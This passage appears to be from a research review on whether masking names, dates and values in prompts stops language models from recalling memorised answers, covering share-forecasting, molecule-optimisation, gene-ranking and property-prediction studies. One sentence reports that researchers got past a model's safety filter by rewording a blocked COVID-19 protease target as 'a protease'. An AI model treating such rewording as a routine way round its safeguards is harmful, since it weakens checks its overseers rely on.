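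Masked companies were harder to identify from shorter texts. Given at least ten masked headlines about one company from one month, GPT-4o named the company 21% of the time, or 70% for the seven technology giants. Given a single headline, it was right only 7.5% of the time, even among the largest companies. Picking one of them at random would be right 1.4% of the time, but always naming the company with the most headlines would be right 7.0% of the time, so single headlines helped the model very little.

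Identifying a company lets a model recall what happened to its shares only if the model learned that in training. GPT-4o named the company in 29% of the groups of headlines published after its training cutoff and in 28% of those from the 21 months before it. It cannot have memorised the later headlines or anything that followed them, so it presumably recognised those companies from general knowledge of their business.

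*The Memorization Problem* reports that masking fails because models reconstruct the companies and dates. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) restates this as masking failing to prevent recall, but the masked transcripts show only the reconstruction. A separate experiment by Lopez-Lira and colleagues comes closer to showing recall. They gave GPT-4o a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, and asked for the date and the next trading day's level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. For days before its training cutoff, the model got the month and year right 90% of the time, and its error on the index was roughly twenty times smaller than for later days. It apparently worked out the date and then recalled the index level, although the headlines still contained the names of people and companies. Busch and colleagues' work on boiling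 points measures recall under masking more directly.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that masking prevents recall if the real model would give the same answer to the masked question as an imaginary model that had the same training but never saw the later events. For the BASF agent, the imaginary model would know how distillation works but would have read nothing about making ethylbenzene. Nobody can run that comparison on a finished commercial model, so evaluators use identification tests instead.

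Those tests can show that a mask has failed, but not that it has worked. If a model doesn't name the masked item, another prompt might still draw out the name, or the model might use something it remembers about the industry or the period without knowing which company it is reading about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore reject dropping the identified items and analysing the rest. Their logic is sound, but it doesn't show how large the remaining problem is. Heavy use of remembered names becomes much less likely when ten strong models all fail to identify the item in nearly every case, as in KTD-FIN.

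### Recognising a company without remembering its returns

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on news about S&P 500 companies. These are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The researchers replaced names with phrases such as "the company" and "an executive", made dates vague and removed all price movements. They kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share, because those figures are the news. A separately written program then checked for leaks and found names, tickers or dates in fewer than 0.5% of the texts.

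Models had to match each of 400 masked texts to the right company from four candidates in the same sector, with similar sizes and amounts of news. Commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, while Laya, a model with public weights, did so in 32%.

The baseline was 28% instead of 25% because a guesser could still gain a little by choosing the company with the most news. With randomly drawn alternatives, this strategy alone would have scored 36%. Dehkordi and colleagues decided in advance that any model scoring above 40% would fail, and every commercial model they tested failed.

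Dehkordi and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the commercial models' forecasts relied on remembered returns. They compared the forecasts with share price moves using a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. The correlation was 0.074 to 0.077 for the move between the previous close and the next morning's opening, and about zero for the rest of the day.

Laya showed the same split although it barely recognised the companies, so recognition isn't necessary for the pattern. But its overnight correlation was only 0.037, about half that of the commercial models. Recognition could explain some of the difference, but the commercial models could also be better at interpreting the text.

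Showing the names also made almost no difference. On 5,923 texts, the correlation between the full day's move and the forecasts of d1-ultra, the model that recognised companies most often, was 0.026 with masking and 0.029 without. Because the model could still identify many of the masked companies, this gap will be smaller than it would have been if masking had fully worked. If the model either recognised a company or guessed at the 28% baseline, its 74% score means it recognised about 64% of the companies. Masking then worked for only the other 36%, and dividing the gap of 0.003 by 0.36 gives about 0.008. This calculation is rough, since correlations don't average the way scores do, but the corrected gap is still very small.

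Finally, the commercial models' forecasts got worse between the last quarter of 2025 and the first seven months of 2026, as most other models' did. Dehkordi and colleagues argue that a model which had seen the later period in training would not have lost accuracy. Taken alone, this is their weakest argument, because the developers don't disclose what the models were trained on. A model whose training data ended around the start of 2026 could have remembered returns from the first period but not the second, which would produce the same decline. But an older language model with a stated cutoff of April 2024 could not have remembered either period, and its score still fell from 0.052 to 0.001 on a smaller sample, so something other than memory was evidently making the forecasts worse.

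Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this tests memorisation. They have preregistered a test that uses news published after the models' release, but have not yet run it.

### Why 3% and 74% are not on the same scale

Naming one stock out of 300 is far harder than choosing one company out of four, so the figures don't show that KTD-FIN's mask is some 25 times better than the one for company news. Even when each attacker is measured against its baseline, the order of the two masks depends on whether the comparison uses ratios or differences. The best KTD-FIN attacker scored ten times its baseline and d1-ultra only 2.6 times, but d1-ultra beat its baseline by 46 percentage points and the KTD-FIN attacker by less than three.

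The same knowledge can produce both kinds of score. Suppose a model can narrow 300 stocks down to 100 but can't choose among those. If it is asked to name the stock, it will be right 1% of the time. If it is given the right stock and three others drawn at random, it will be right about 60% of the time. Each wrong candidate has about a two in three chance of falling outside its shortlist, so the model can often rule out most or all of them.

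Dehkordi and colleagues made their test harder than this by matching the candidates on sector, size and news, so their models needed clues specific to the company. The two studies also used different markets, models and kinds of data. A company is probably easier to identify from its news than from its share prices, but measuring the difference would require testing the same models on both in the same format.

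A masked chemical is likely to be easier to identify from its data than a masked share, because chemical data, like news, are repeated in many documents. Benzene's boiling point is fixed, and many tables and textbooks list it, whereas few documents repeat a particular month of share prices figure by figure. Neither Zhu nor Dehkordi and their colleagues tested chemicals, however.

### Testing a chemical agent

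An adequate test for an agent like BASF's would start with everything available to it: the prompt, the list of reactions, the tool outputs and any files it can open. Testing the boiling points alone would miss clues that appear only in combination. The evaluator should give all of this to the model that designed the process and to several others, since a different model may detect more.

It is safer to ask the agent what A and B are after the run has finished, and to also ask fresh copies of the model that have seen only the first few tool outputs. Asking before the design begins would invite the agent to identify A and B, and could change the design. The answers show what the model can identify when asked. To find out whether the agent identified A and B unprompted, the evaluator also has to search its notes and code for real names and for facts that nobody supplied.

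The test should include both free naming and multiple choice. For free naming, the model could list its five best guesses for each substance, with its confidence. For multiple choice, the wrong answers need to have boiling points close to that of the right one. Offering benzene, water, glycerol and methane for a liquid that boils at 79.7 °C would test only whether the model can recall a few boiling points. Choosing among benzene, cyclohexane and butanone would require it to use the reactions or azeotropes as well. A simple program that picks the nearest boiling point from a table would be a suitable baseline.

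Besides asking the model to name the substances, the evaluator should ask which industrial process the data describe and whether the model can recall a published design for it, because the main concern is often a remembered flowsheet. A model can also recognise a type of problem without naming anything in it, much as models can recognise a familiar planning puzzle after its objects are renamed.

The evaluator could check whether the model has recognised a substance without naming it by asking about facts that the data do not contain. In the dioxane case, the question could be whether C is safe to handle. An answer that mentions leukaemia would show that the model had recognised benzene, even if it didn't give that name when asked. The evaluator could also include a few invented liquids, with properties that match no real substance, to measure how often the model confidently identifies them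 as real ones.

The evaluator should also run every task with names and report named and masked scores separately for the items the model identified and those it did not. If the model also scores higher on the identified items in the named run, those items were probably easier to begin with, and the simple correction for q will be misleading.

Testing this requires far more than five cases. If a model failed to identify anything in five independent tasks, its true identification rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence limit. After 200 such failures, the limit falls to about 1.5%. This calculation holds only if the tasks use different chemicals, but benzene appears in four of BASF's five cases.

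## Named and masked runs compared in chemistry and biology agents

An evaluator needs both a named run and a masked run of the same task to measure what names contribute. The BASF study has only the masked run. A paired design includes both runs and keeps the agent, tools, number of attempts and scoring the same.

Deciding what to hide in the masked run can be hard, because an agent's prompt may contain a task title, a description of the goal and a list of example molecules, any of which can give the answer away. Qin and colleagues showed or hid each of these separately, using the molecule-search benchmark that includes the task "celecoxib_rediscovery".

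### Fifty guesses at a molecule

The benchmark, Practical Molecular Optimization (PMO), has 23 tasks. In each, the agent writes a molecule as a SMILES string and a scoring program returns a number from 0 to 1. For celecoxib_rediscovery, the number measures how closely the molecule's structure resembles celecoxib. For drd2, it is the molecule's predicted activity against the dopamine D2 receptor, a brain protein that many antipsychotic drugs block.

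Qin and colleagues let agents have 50 molecules scored per task, whereas conventional search programs typically need thousands. The result for a task is roughly the average, over the 50 attempts, of the best score up to that point, so an early success counts for more than a late one. An agent whose first molecule scores 1 gets 0.98, the maximum under their formula. An agent stuck at 0.2 for 25 attempts that then finds a perfect molecule gets about 0.59. The results for all 23 tasks add up to at most 22.5.

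Their agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. It first looked up the task in a list of reference molecules that the researchers had prepared, and scored the molecules it found there along with benzene, biphenyl and aspirin. It then wrote a hypothesis about what makes a molecule score well, and proposed new molecules five at a time, using its five best results so far.

In the masked versions, the task name became "task_42" and the description became a note that the scoring rule was unknown. The researchers could also empty the list of reference molecules. This gave four conditions, C1 to C4:

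| | References shown | References hidden | Effect of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description shown | 14.44 (C1) | 6.07 (C2) | 8.37 |
| Name and description hidden | 13.98 (C3) | 4.85 (C4) | 9.13 |
| Effect of name and description | 0.46 | 1.22 | |

On average, the references added 8.75 points and the names and descriptions added 0.84. For comparison, REINVENT, a conventional program that trains a molecule generator by trial and error, scores 7.06 with the same number of attempts.

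In a fifth condition, C5, the agent learned only the form of the objective. For celecoxib, it was told to maximise a score that measured similarity to a hidden reference. The total was 5.39, only 0.54 more than with no information, so the agent's trouble in C4 did not come mainly from not knowing what kind of problem it was solving.

### When the answer is in another field

Most of the fall from 14.44 to 4.85 has nothing to do with the model's memory, because the reference molecules were in the prompt. For the rediscovery tasks, they included the molecule the agent was supposed to find.

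Qin and colleagues confirmed this with a program that has no language model. It submits the reference, then up to five more molecules prepared for the task, and spends its remaining attempts on one-atom changes to the best molecule so far. It scored 12.16, or 84% of the full agent's total. It reached about 0.98 on seven tasks, and it beat the agent by 0.916 to 0.716 on the task named after the allergy drug fexofenadine. A retrieval-only baseline like this is worth running whenever a prompt contains examples, because it shows how much of its score an agent could get by copying.

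The task drd2 shows the effect most clearly, while one named after the diabetes drug sitagliptin follows a different pattern:

| Task | C1: name and references | C2: name only | C3: references only | C4: neither | Retrieval-only program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drd2 | 0.980 | 0.017 | 0.980 | 0.012 | 0.980 |
| sitagliptin_mpo | 0.278 | 0.599 | 0.313 | 0.006 | 0.180 |

For drd2, the list contained haloperidol, an antipsychotic that scores about 0.99. The agent submitted it and needed no further search. Hiding the name "drd2" made no difference as long as haloperidol stayed on the list. An evaluator who ran only C1 and C3 would see no gap and might conclude that the agent had worked out the answer from its scores. The equivalent mistake with the BASF agent would be to rename acetone "A" but leave a published acetone flowsheet in the project folder.

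Copying sitagliptin scores poorly on the sitagliptin task, which rewards a molecule with the same formula and physical properties but a different structure. With the references hidden, the name and description raised the score from 0.006 to 0.599, apparently by providing information the agent could use in a real search.

However, that 0.599 comes from one run, and the agent did much worse when it also had the references, so chance probably played a large part. The sitagliptin task alone accounts for almost half of the 1.22 points that names added when the references were hidden.

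Qin and colleagues ran C2 and C3 only once but repeated C1 and C4 three times on eight of the tasks. C1 scored higher than C4 on all eight, with a total of 5.55 against 1.77. The spread of those repeats suggests that, if tasks vary independently, chance alone would shift the difference between two 23-task totals by about 0.3. The effect of the references is far larger, but the 0.46 points that names added when the references were present could easily be noise. More repeats would have been cheap, as all 147 language-model runs together cost 62 US cents.

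### A stronger model may need only the name

The small effect of names also depends on how much the model has memorised. When gpt-4o-mini was given the name celecoxib and a description of the score but no reference, its score reached only 0.232, so it apparently could not write down celecoxib's structure in 50 attempts.

In *SEISMO*, Krüger, Hunklinger and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on the same 23 tasks with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Their prompt for celecoxib also gives the name without the structure, yet the agent scored 0.990 in all three runs. Under their slightly different calculation of the area, an agent scores 0.990 if its first molecule is perfect. The result for drd2 was the same, although that prompt names only the receptor and no molecule that acts on it. The name alone had the same effect for Claude Opus 4.5 as the list of references had for gpt-4o-mini.

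Krüger and colleagues also ran the agent without any task description, and had the model propose 50 molecules without seeing any scores. The totals were:

| | Task description shown | Task description hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees its scores | 18.12 | 8.50 |
| Model never sees a score | 16.43 | 4.62 |

When given descriptions, a model that learned nothing from its attempts still got 91% of the full agent's total. It serves the same purpose as the retrieval-only program, but retrieves from its own memory. This result is the best evidence that a high score on this benchmark is a poor indicator of how well an agent searches.

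The 9.62-point gap between 18.12 and 8.50 can't be attributed to names alone either, because some of the descriptions contain far more than a name. The one for osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, includes the drug's SMILES string and the complete scoring formula, and the descriptions of tasks with a target molecular formula include that formula. Krüger and colleagues warn readers about this. Celecoxib and drd2 are cleaner comparisons because their prompts contain no structure.

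They also argue that withholding the description is artificial, because anyone who can score molecules already knows what the score is for, so an agent used in practice would have that information. They regard the model's prior knowledge as a strength. This argument is good in the case of drd2, since a chemist looking for new molecules that act on the D2 receptor would start from the known ones. It is weaker for celecoxib_rediscovery, because nobody who knows they want celecoxib needs to search for it. A benchmark built on such tasks can show that an agent is useful when the answer is already published, but not what it would do with an unstudied target.

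Krüger and colleagues tested that directly with a protein that has no known binding molecules and no measured structure. A prediction program, Boltz-2, estimated how likely each proposed molecule was to bind. Giving the agent the protein's sequence made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model had nothing to remember about the protein. The agent did best when it also received a list of the parts of the protein closest to each molecule it had tried. It then reached a predicted binding probability of about 0.75 in 50 attempts, about 0.20 higher than the conventional programs.

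When the researchers named the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19 as a target, the model's safety filters blocked the request. The researchers had to call it "a protease" instead, so even their "described" runs on that target were partly masked.

### What a masked agent can still do

Masked agents still learn from their scores. In the SEISMO experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 used feedback to improve its molecules without being told what the score measured. Feedback raised its total from 4.62 to 8.50, above REINVENT's 7.06.

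The model may sometimes have guessed the masked target, though. Qin and colleagues ran the same model on drd2 five times without a description. In one run, its third molecule had a structure typical of drugs that act on the D2 receptor, and the score jumped from 0.0002 to 0.64. The other four runs had no such jump. The target in another task, jnk3, is a kinase, a type of enzyme. In a masked run of that task, the model wrote that it was trying a structure like that of a kinase inhibitor. Both are common types of drug, so the model could have reached them by trying common structures in turn, without recognising the benchmark. Either way, it could still use its knowledge of existing drugs after the names were removed.

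Qin and colleagues also built a positive control, a system meant to show that the masked tasks are still solvable. It keeps a population of molecules and has a language model modify the best ones. With names, descriptions and references hidden, it scored 7.39 in 50 attempts. They count this as a win over REINVENT's 7.06, but the 95% confidence interval that Krüger and colleagues give for REINVENT runs from about 6.6 to 7.6, so the two are hard to tell apart. The advantage is clearer after 100 attempts, when the best scores over three repeats add up to 10.24, against 8.72 for REINVENT.

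Hiding the goal can have little effect if the model's job doesn't depend on it. In *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026), a language model with chemistry tools suggests reactions for modifying a molecule, and a separately trained policy guides the search over several steps. The model's suggestions were about as good without a description of the objective. Masking the objective doesn't remove the model's knowledge of methods, such as which reactions are likely to work.

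A good masked score also isn't evidence of reasoning if the task is too easy. In a second benchmark, Qin and colleagues had their agent modify 50 starting molecules to bind more tightly to one of ten proteins, as scored by a standard docking program. The agent improved the estimated binding by 0.81 kcal/mol on average, while a program that attached small groups such as chlorine or methyl at random positions improved it by 0.98. The docking program tends to give better scores to molecules with any small greasy group added, so the task required neither recall nor reasoning. Masking can't detect this weakness, so Qin and colleagues recommend also reporting a random baseline.

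### Ranking genes with the names hidden

In these molecule searches, the evaluator can use a scoring program to tell which run did better. Other tasks often have no such program, so the evaluator can only compare what the model chose in each run. Cuccarese developed a protocol for this comparison while building a system that looks for drug targets.

The analyst finds the columns that contain names and replaces each name with a code such as "Gene_088". The same gene gets the same code in every table, so the model can still combine data from several sources. Next, the analyst looks for other columns that could reveal a gene's identity and rescales them, groups their values into ranges or removes them. The analyst then shuffles the rows and sends the named and masked versions to the same model in separate, fresh sessions. Finally, the analyst compares the two answers and translates the codes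 back into names.

The protocol keeps the column headings, units and data sources because the model can't interpret the numbers without them. Disease names are a harder case because they define the task but also prompt the model to recall which genes are well known in that disease.

Cuccarese applied this to four cancers. For each cancer, Claude received 100 candidate genes, each with seven numerical features, such as how often the gene is mutated, and ranked the 20 best drug targets.

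| Cancer | Choices shared by both runs, out of 20 | Targets of approved drugs found, named / masked |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 | 6 / 6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 16 | 1 / 1 |
| Colorectal cancer | 18 | 1 / 1 |
| Glioblastoma (a brain cancer) | 15 | 3 / 3 |

On average, hiding the names changed 16% of the model's choices. The four lists contained only 11 approved targets, and the model found all of them with and without the names. Cuccarese takes this to mean that masking doesn't harm the recovery of known targets. That may be true, but the named run had no room to do better, so these results can't show whether names help.

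The changes also seem to favour well-known genes. In glioblastoma, PTEN, a gene long studied in cancer research, rose from 15th to third when the model saw its name. DPP8 fell from third to ninth, although it had the strongest values in the table for three of the features.

The written reasons are more direct evidence that the names mattered, because some contain facts that aren't in the data. When KRAS was named, for example, its ranking came with a remark about successful drugs. But as with the share-trading agents, a stated reason doesn't prove that the fact changed the choice.

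The masked reasons for KRAS may contain outside knowledge too. In a table comparing the two explanations, Cuccarese lists a mutation hotspot at "codon 12" as common to both and quotes the masked run's mention of mutations in a "GTPase domain". Both are well-known facts about KRAS, and neither is among the seven features that the model is supposed to have received. The table also gives a mutation frequency of 38%, while the main text gives 42.1%, so the table may come from a different version of the data. If it doesn't, the model probably recognised KRAS despite the code, and the masked ranking also involved some recall.

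Cuccarese then tried the protocol on shares. Claude ranked the 20 best-value companies in the S&P 500 from their financial figures, with and without ticker symbols, the codes that identify shares on an exchange. The figures were relative to each company's sector, to make the largest companies harder to recognise. Over five pairs of runs with different random seeds, the named and masked lists shared 13 of the 20 companies on average.

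### How much would have changed anyway

Cuccarese's central claim is that masking provides auditability, meaning that an analyst can measure how much of an answer came from the supplied data and how much from the model's memory, but does not provide accuracy. The point about accuracy is sound. Nobody has tested in a laboratory whether the new genes on the masked lists are better drug targets than those on the named lists, and prior knowledge, such as the fact that KRAS is a proven target, may well improve a ranking.

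The experiments lack a control needed to support the first half of the claim. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so two named runs would also disagree to some extent. Cuccarese ran each version once per cancer and does not report how closely repeated runs of one version agree. In the share rankings, the named and masked lists had 12 to 14 companies in common across five seeds, but this doesn't show how much the lists would have overlapped if the names had not been changed.

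An evaluator can estimate this by running each version several times and comparing three kinds of pair:

excess change = average overlap within versions − overlap between versions

Suppose that a named and a masked list share 13 of their 20 companies, so seven differ. If two named lists share 16 companies on average and two masked lists share 15, the average overlap within versions is 15.5, and 4.5 companies would be expected to differ even without a change of version. Only the remaining 2.5 changes could then be attributed to the names. If repeated runs always gave the same list, the names would account for all seven. Cuccarese's results are compatible with either case.

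The same gap weakens another of the paper's findings. Cuccarese observes that names matter most when the data are ambiguous, because the two lists differed most for glioblastoma, where many genes have similar values. But small random differences also reorder candidates more when they are nearly tied, so two identical runs would probably disagree more on glioblastoma than on leukaemia.

A consistent direction of change is better evidence, since chance should push a famous name down as often as up. Two health insurers, with the tickers ELV and CI, rose in four of the five named rankings. But if every shift were a coin toss, about 19% of companies would rise at least four times out of five, so we would expect a few in a list of 20. A convincing test would choose the famous names in advance and check whether they rise as a group.

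Even without random variation, the number of changed choices would not measure how much of an answer came from memory. KRAS is on both colorectal cancer lists, so it counts as unchanged, though the model gave different reasons for it. The comparison is most useful for pointing an analyst to choices that deserve a second look, such as DPP8. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much if some of the flagged choices are noise.

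Other researchers have measured the variation between runs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* repeats every combination of dataset, model and prompt 15 times. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents multiple-choice questions about measurements of gene activity in single cells. Agents based on three Claude models gave the same answer in 98% of repeated runs on the same data. Reordering the cells and genes, which doesn't alter the evidence, also left 98% of answers unchanged. Because the answers vary so little at random, a larger change in them must have some other cause.

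Zhang and Li then replaced every gene name with a code in ten of the questions, including in the answer options and the background text. They ran each version with and without the data files. Masking the names cut the agents' accuracy from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, when they had no data files, but barely changed it when they did.

The gap in scores between named and masked runs was near zero when the data were unedited, as they would be in an ordinary benchmark. The agents could have answered most of the named questions from memory, and they could answer the masked ones from the data, so the similar scores did not show which source they relied on when they had both. To find out, Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different answer. The agents gave the new answer in 58% of runs with the real names showing and in 93% with the names hidden. They could analyse the data, but when they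 recognised the genes they often kept the answer they remembered.

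## Removing chemical information in steps

Zhang and Li hid only the gene names. A prompt about a molecule usually contains several other clues, including the name of the property to predict, the values in the examples and the SMILES string. Busch and colleagues removed these clues in different combinations to see which ones the models were using. They published their study in March 2026 and later revised it to add a test of whether masking stops models from recalling values they have certainly memorised.

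Nine models from 2025 (three sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5) predicted three properties from well-known chemical datasets, all from before 2018. The properties were solubility in water, lipophilicity (how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water) and atomisation energy (the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into single atoms). The atomisation energies come from the QM7 dataset.

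### The six levels

| Level | Description of the property | Target values | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "log solubility" | original | SMILES |
| 2 | "related to solubility" | rescaled | SMILES |
| 3 | "molecular property" | original | SMILES |
| 4 | "molecular property" | rescaled | SMILES |
| 5 | "sample property" | original | scrambled |
| 6 | "sample property" | rescaled | scrambled |

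Level 3 hides the property's name better than level 2 but restores the original values, so the levels don't hide steadily more information. Restoring the values turns out to matter a great deal.

To rescale the values, Busch and colleagues reversed their order and stretched them to a range from 0 to 100:

rescaled value = 100 × (highest value − value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Scrambling a structure replaces each atom symbol, bracket and bond sign with a fixed substitute character. Levels 5 and 6 also remove all chemical vocabulary from the prompt, which addresses the model as a "machine learning model" instead of a "professional chemist".

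Here is an invented record as it would appear at three of the levels, in a dataset whose values run from −10 to 2:

| | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 4-chlorohexan-1-ol | 4-chlorohexan-1-ol | not shown |
| Structure | `CCC(Cl)CCCO` | `CCC(Cl)CCCO` | `kkkpwtkkkm` |
| Property | log solubility (mol/L) | molecular property | sample property |
| Value | −2.80 | −2.80 | 40.0 |

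The last value is 100 × (2 + 2.80) ÷ 12 = 40. In the scrambled string, `k` stands for carbon, `w` for chlorine and `m` for oxygen, while `p` and `t` replace the brackets. The string keeps the molecule's pattern, so a reader who worked out the code could draw the molecule.

Busch and colleagues write that the models received only SMILES strings, but the prompts they print for the first four levels also include each molecule's name. Those prompts therefore hide what the question is about but still identify the substance. The kind of masking used in the BASF study begins at level 5.

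### Checking the digits for recall

Before masking anything, Busch and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the datasets. They gave no examples and asked for the values directly, in a prompt that named the dataset and told the model that it knew the data very well. They then counted matching digits. The second-digit retention, for instance, is

answers matching the first two digits ÷ answers matching the first digit

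If the listed value is 136, an answer of 131 counts in both the numerator and the denominator of retention, while an answer of 142 counts only in the denominator. Retention is about 10% for a model that estimates and close to 100% for one that recalls. Retention is a better test than the plain match rate because it depends little on how well a model can estimate the first digit.

The results for all nine models together were:

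| Data | Median correlation | Second-digit retention | Third-digit retention | First three digits correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.78 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 0.33% |
| Lipophilicity | 0.39 | 11.6% | 11.0% | 0.33% |
| QM7 | 0.01 | 17.8% | 7.6% | 0.16% |
| Antiviral potency (2025) | 0.37 | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.13% |
| Atomic weights | 1.00 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Boiling points | 0.88 | 81.7% | 83.8% | 42.2% |

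The last three rows are controls. The antiviral data were unpublished at the models' training cutoffs, so the models cannot have memorised them. The 41 atomic weights and 45 boiling points come from standard tables and Wikipedia, where the models have almost certainly seen them many times. The three benchmarks clearly resemble the antiviral data.

The 17.8% figure for QM7 looks suspicious. Busch and colleagues trace it to the dataset, in which some second digits are more common than others, which makes lucky matches more frequent. The figure also comes almost entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If that model had been recalling values, the third digit should have matched too, but it matched only 7.4% of the time.

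The match rates also limit how much verbatim recall could explain. The models gave about 39,000 scorable answers on solubility, and 130 of them had the first three digits right. Even if all 130 were memorized, verbatim recall would explain only one answer in 300. This test would not detect a vague memory of the values. But the models' correlation on lipophilicity was hardly better than on the antiviral data they had never seen, so a vague memory could not have helped much.

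### Masking values the models had memorised

The boiling points and atomic weights directly test the masking, because the models could recall these values. Busch and colleagues ran both sets through the levels, this time with examples in the prompt, and again measured second-digit retention.

| Level | Boiling points: three digits correct | Boiling points: retention | Atomic weights: retention |
|---|---|---|---|
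| 1 | 61.1% | 87% | 100% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 52% | 77% |
| 3 | 51.4% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 27% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% | – |
| 6 | 0.3% | 13% | – |

Hiding the property's name had little effect. Retention fell from 87% to 83% for boiling points and did not fall for atomic weights. A model given "56" beside acetone and "100" beside water can infer that the "molecular property" is the boiling point, much as models identified companies from masked news. Only the smallest models depended on the name: GPT-5 nano fell from 66% to 11%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90%.

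Rescaling the values worked better, but how well depended on the model. GPT-5 mini fell to zero at level 2, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 79% at that level and 56% at level 4. Busch and colleagues conclude that the stronger models recalled the real value and then worked out the conversion from the examples.

Undoing a linear rescaling takes very little arithmetic, because two known points fix a straight line. Suppose the prompt lists acetone as 61 and water as 50. A model that recalls their boiling points, 56 and 100 °C, can calculate that a rise of 44 degrees lowers the number by 11, or a quarter of a point per degree. Benzene boils at 80 °C, 20 degrees below water, so its number must be 55. The model has recalled benzene's boiling point and converted it, although the answer looks like a prediction from the examples. Newer models are presumably better at this, so simple rescaling probably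 protects even less now.

Retention approached chance only after Busch and colleagues scrambled the structures. At level 5, retention was 18% (95% confidence interval 10% to 27%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly above chance at that level, but no model was at level 6. A small amount of remaining recall would be hard to detect with only 45 compounds, so Busch and colleagues call the suppression "near-complete".

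A strong model could plausibly sometimes decode the scrambled SMILES strings. The scrambling is a simple substitution cipher, and carbon is usually the most common symbol. The substitutions also stay the same across many strings, which gives a solver plenty of evidence. Busch and colleagues did not ask the models to decode the strings, though doing so would have taken little extra work.

### Predictions with 1,000 examples

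In the main experiment, each prompt contained 1,000 molecules with their values, and the model had to predict the value for a new molecule. The prompt's instructions were to study 60 of the examples for patterns, find molecules similar to the new one, and take a weighted average of their values.

Busch and colleagues scored the predictions by correlation, which ignores errors of scale. Predictions that were all twice the true values would still score a perfect 1. This lets them compare original and rescaled values fairly, but a high score doesn't guarantee accurate numbers. They ran each configuration twice, on 150 test molecules, which leaves wide margins of error. The typical 95% interval spans 0.13 for solubility and about 0.3 for lipophilicity.

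These are the correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro, generally the best of the nine models:

| Level | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Removing chemical information in steps barely reduces performance on solubility and produces no trend on QM7, but it halves the correlation for lipophilicity. The lipophilicity drop is well outside the margin of error, and the correlation fell for eight of the nine models.

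The intermediate levels show that most of the loss occurred when the models could no longer recognize the inputs as molecules. With the original values, hiding the property's name lowered the correlation for lipophilicity from 0.72 to 0.65, and hiding the molecules as well lowered it to 0.42. Across all models and datasets, hiding the property's name alone made no detectable difference, while level 5 lowered the correlation by about 0.09 on average.

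They seem to have used that ability to interpret the examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.47 on lipophilicity with no examples at all, relying on what it knew, and 0.35 at level 6, relying on the examples. With both it reached 0.72. (The test without examples used a larger set of molecules, so the first figure is not strictly comparable.)

The paper's own controls contradict both halves of the general rule that Busch and colleagues draw from these results. According to the rule, performance that survives masking, as for solubility, "indicates robust reasoning", and performance that collapses, as for lipophilicity, "indicates contamination or shallow heuristics".

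### What counting characters can achieve

One of those controls is a program that has no built-in chemical knowledge and ignores the order of characters in a SMILES string. It counts how often each character occurs, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results. A standard method called ridge regression sets the weights from the same number of examples. For `CCC(Cl)CCCO`, the program counts some carbons, an oxygen, a chlorine and a pair of parentheses, but has no information about how the atoms connect.

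| Method, with 1,000 examples | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 1 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 6 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Character counts | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Similar molecules (best setting) | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The bottom row is for a program that averages the values of the most similar molecules, which is roughly what the model is prompted to do.

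With the chemical information fully masked, Gemini 2.5 Pro never clearly beat the character counter. On solubility it was slightly ahead, scoring 0.92 to the counter's 0.89, while GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were behind at 0.86 and 0.82. Gemini was slightly behind the counter on lipophilicity and far behind on QM7.

A model can also still count characters after scrambling. The string `kkkpwtkkkm` has as many `k`s as the original has carbon atoms, so a rule such as "more of this character, less soluble" works equally well on both. Solubility predictions may have survived scrambling because solubility is easy to predict from a molecule's size and composition. Busch and colleagues note that it is close to linear in these simple features.

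The other half of the rule conflicts with the digit test, which found no verbatim recall of lipophilicity values. Elsewhere in the paper, Busch and colleagues attribute the drop to pre-trained knowledge and explicitly not to verbatim memorisation, an explanation that fits their evidence much better. A chemist would also use knowledge that one could call shallow, such as the rule that chlorine makes molecules oilier, and on lipophilicity the unmasked model beat both simple programs by a wide margin. The drop mostly measures how much useful chemistry the mask removed.

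Another test gives better evidence that the masked models were learning something from the examples. Busch and colleagues converted the solubility values with a wave instead of a straight line, so that the converted number rises and falls twice as solubility increases. The three largest models still reached correlations of 0.63 to 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the program that averages similar molecules.

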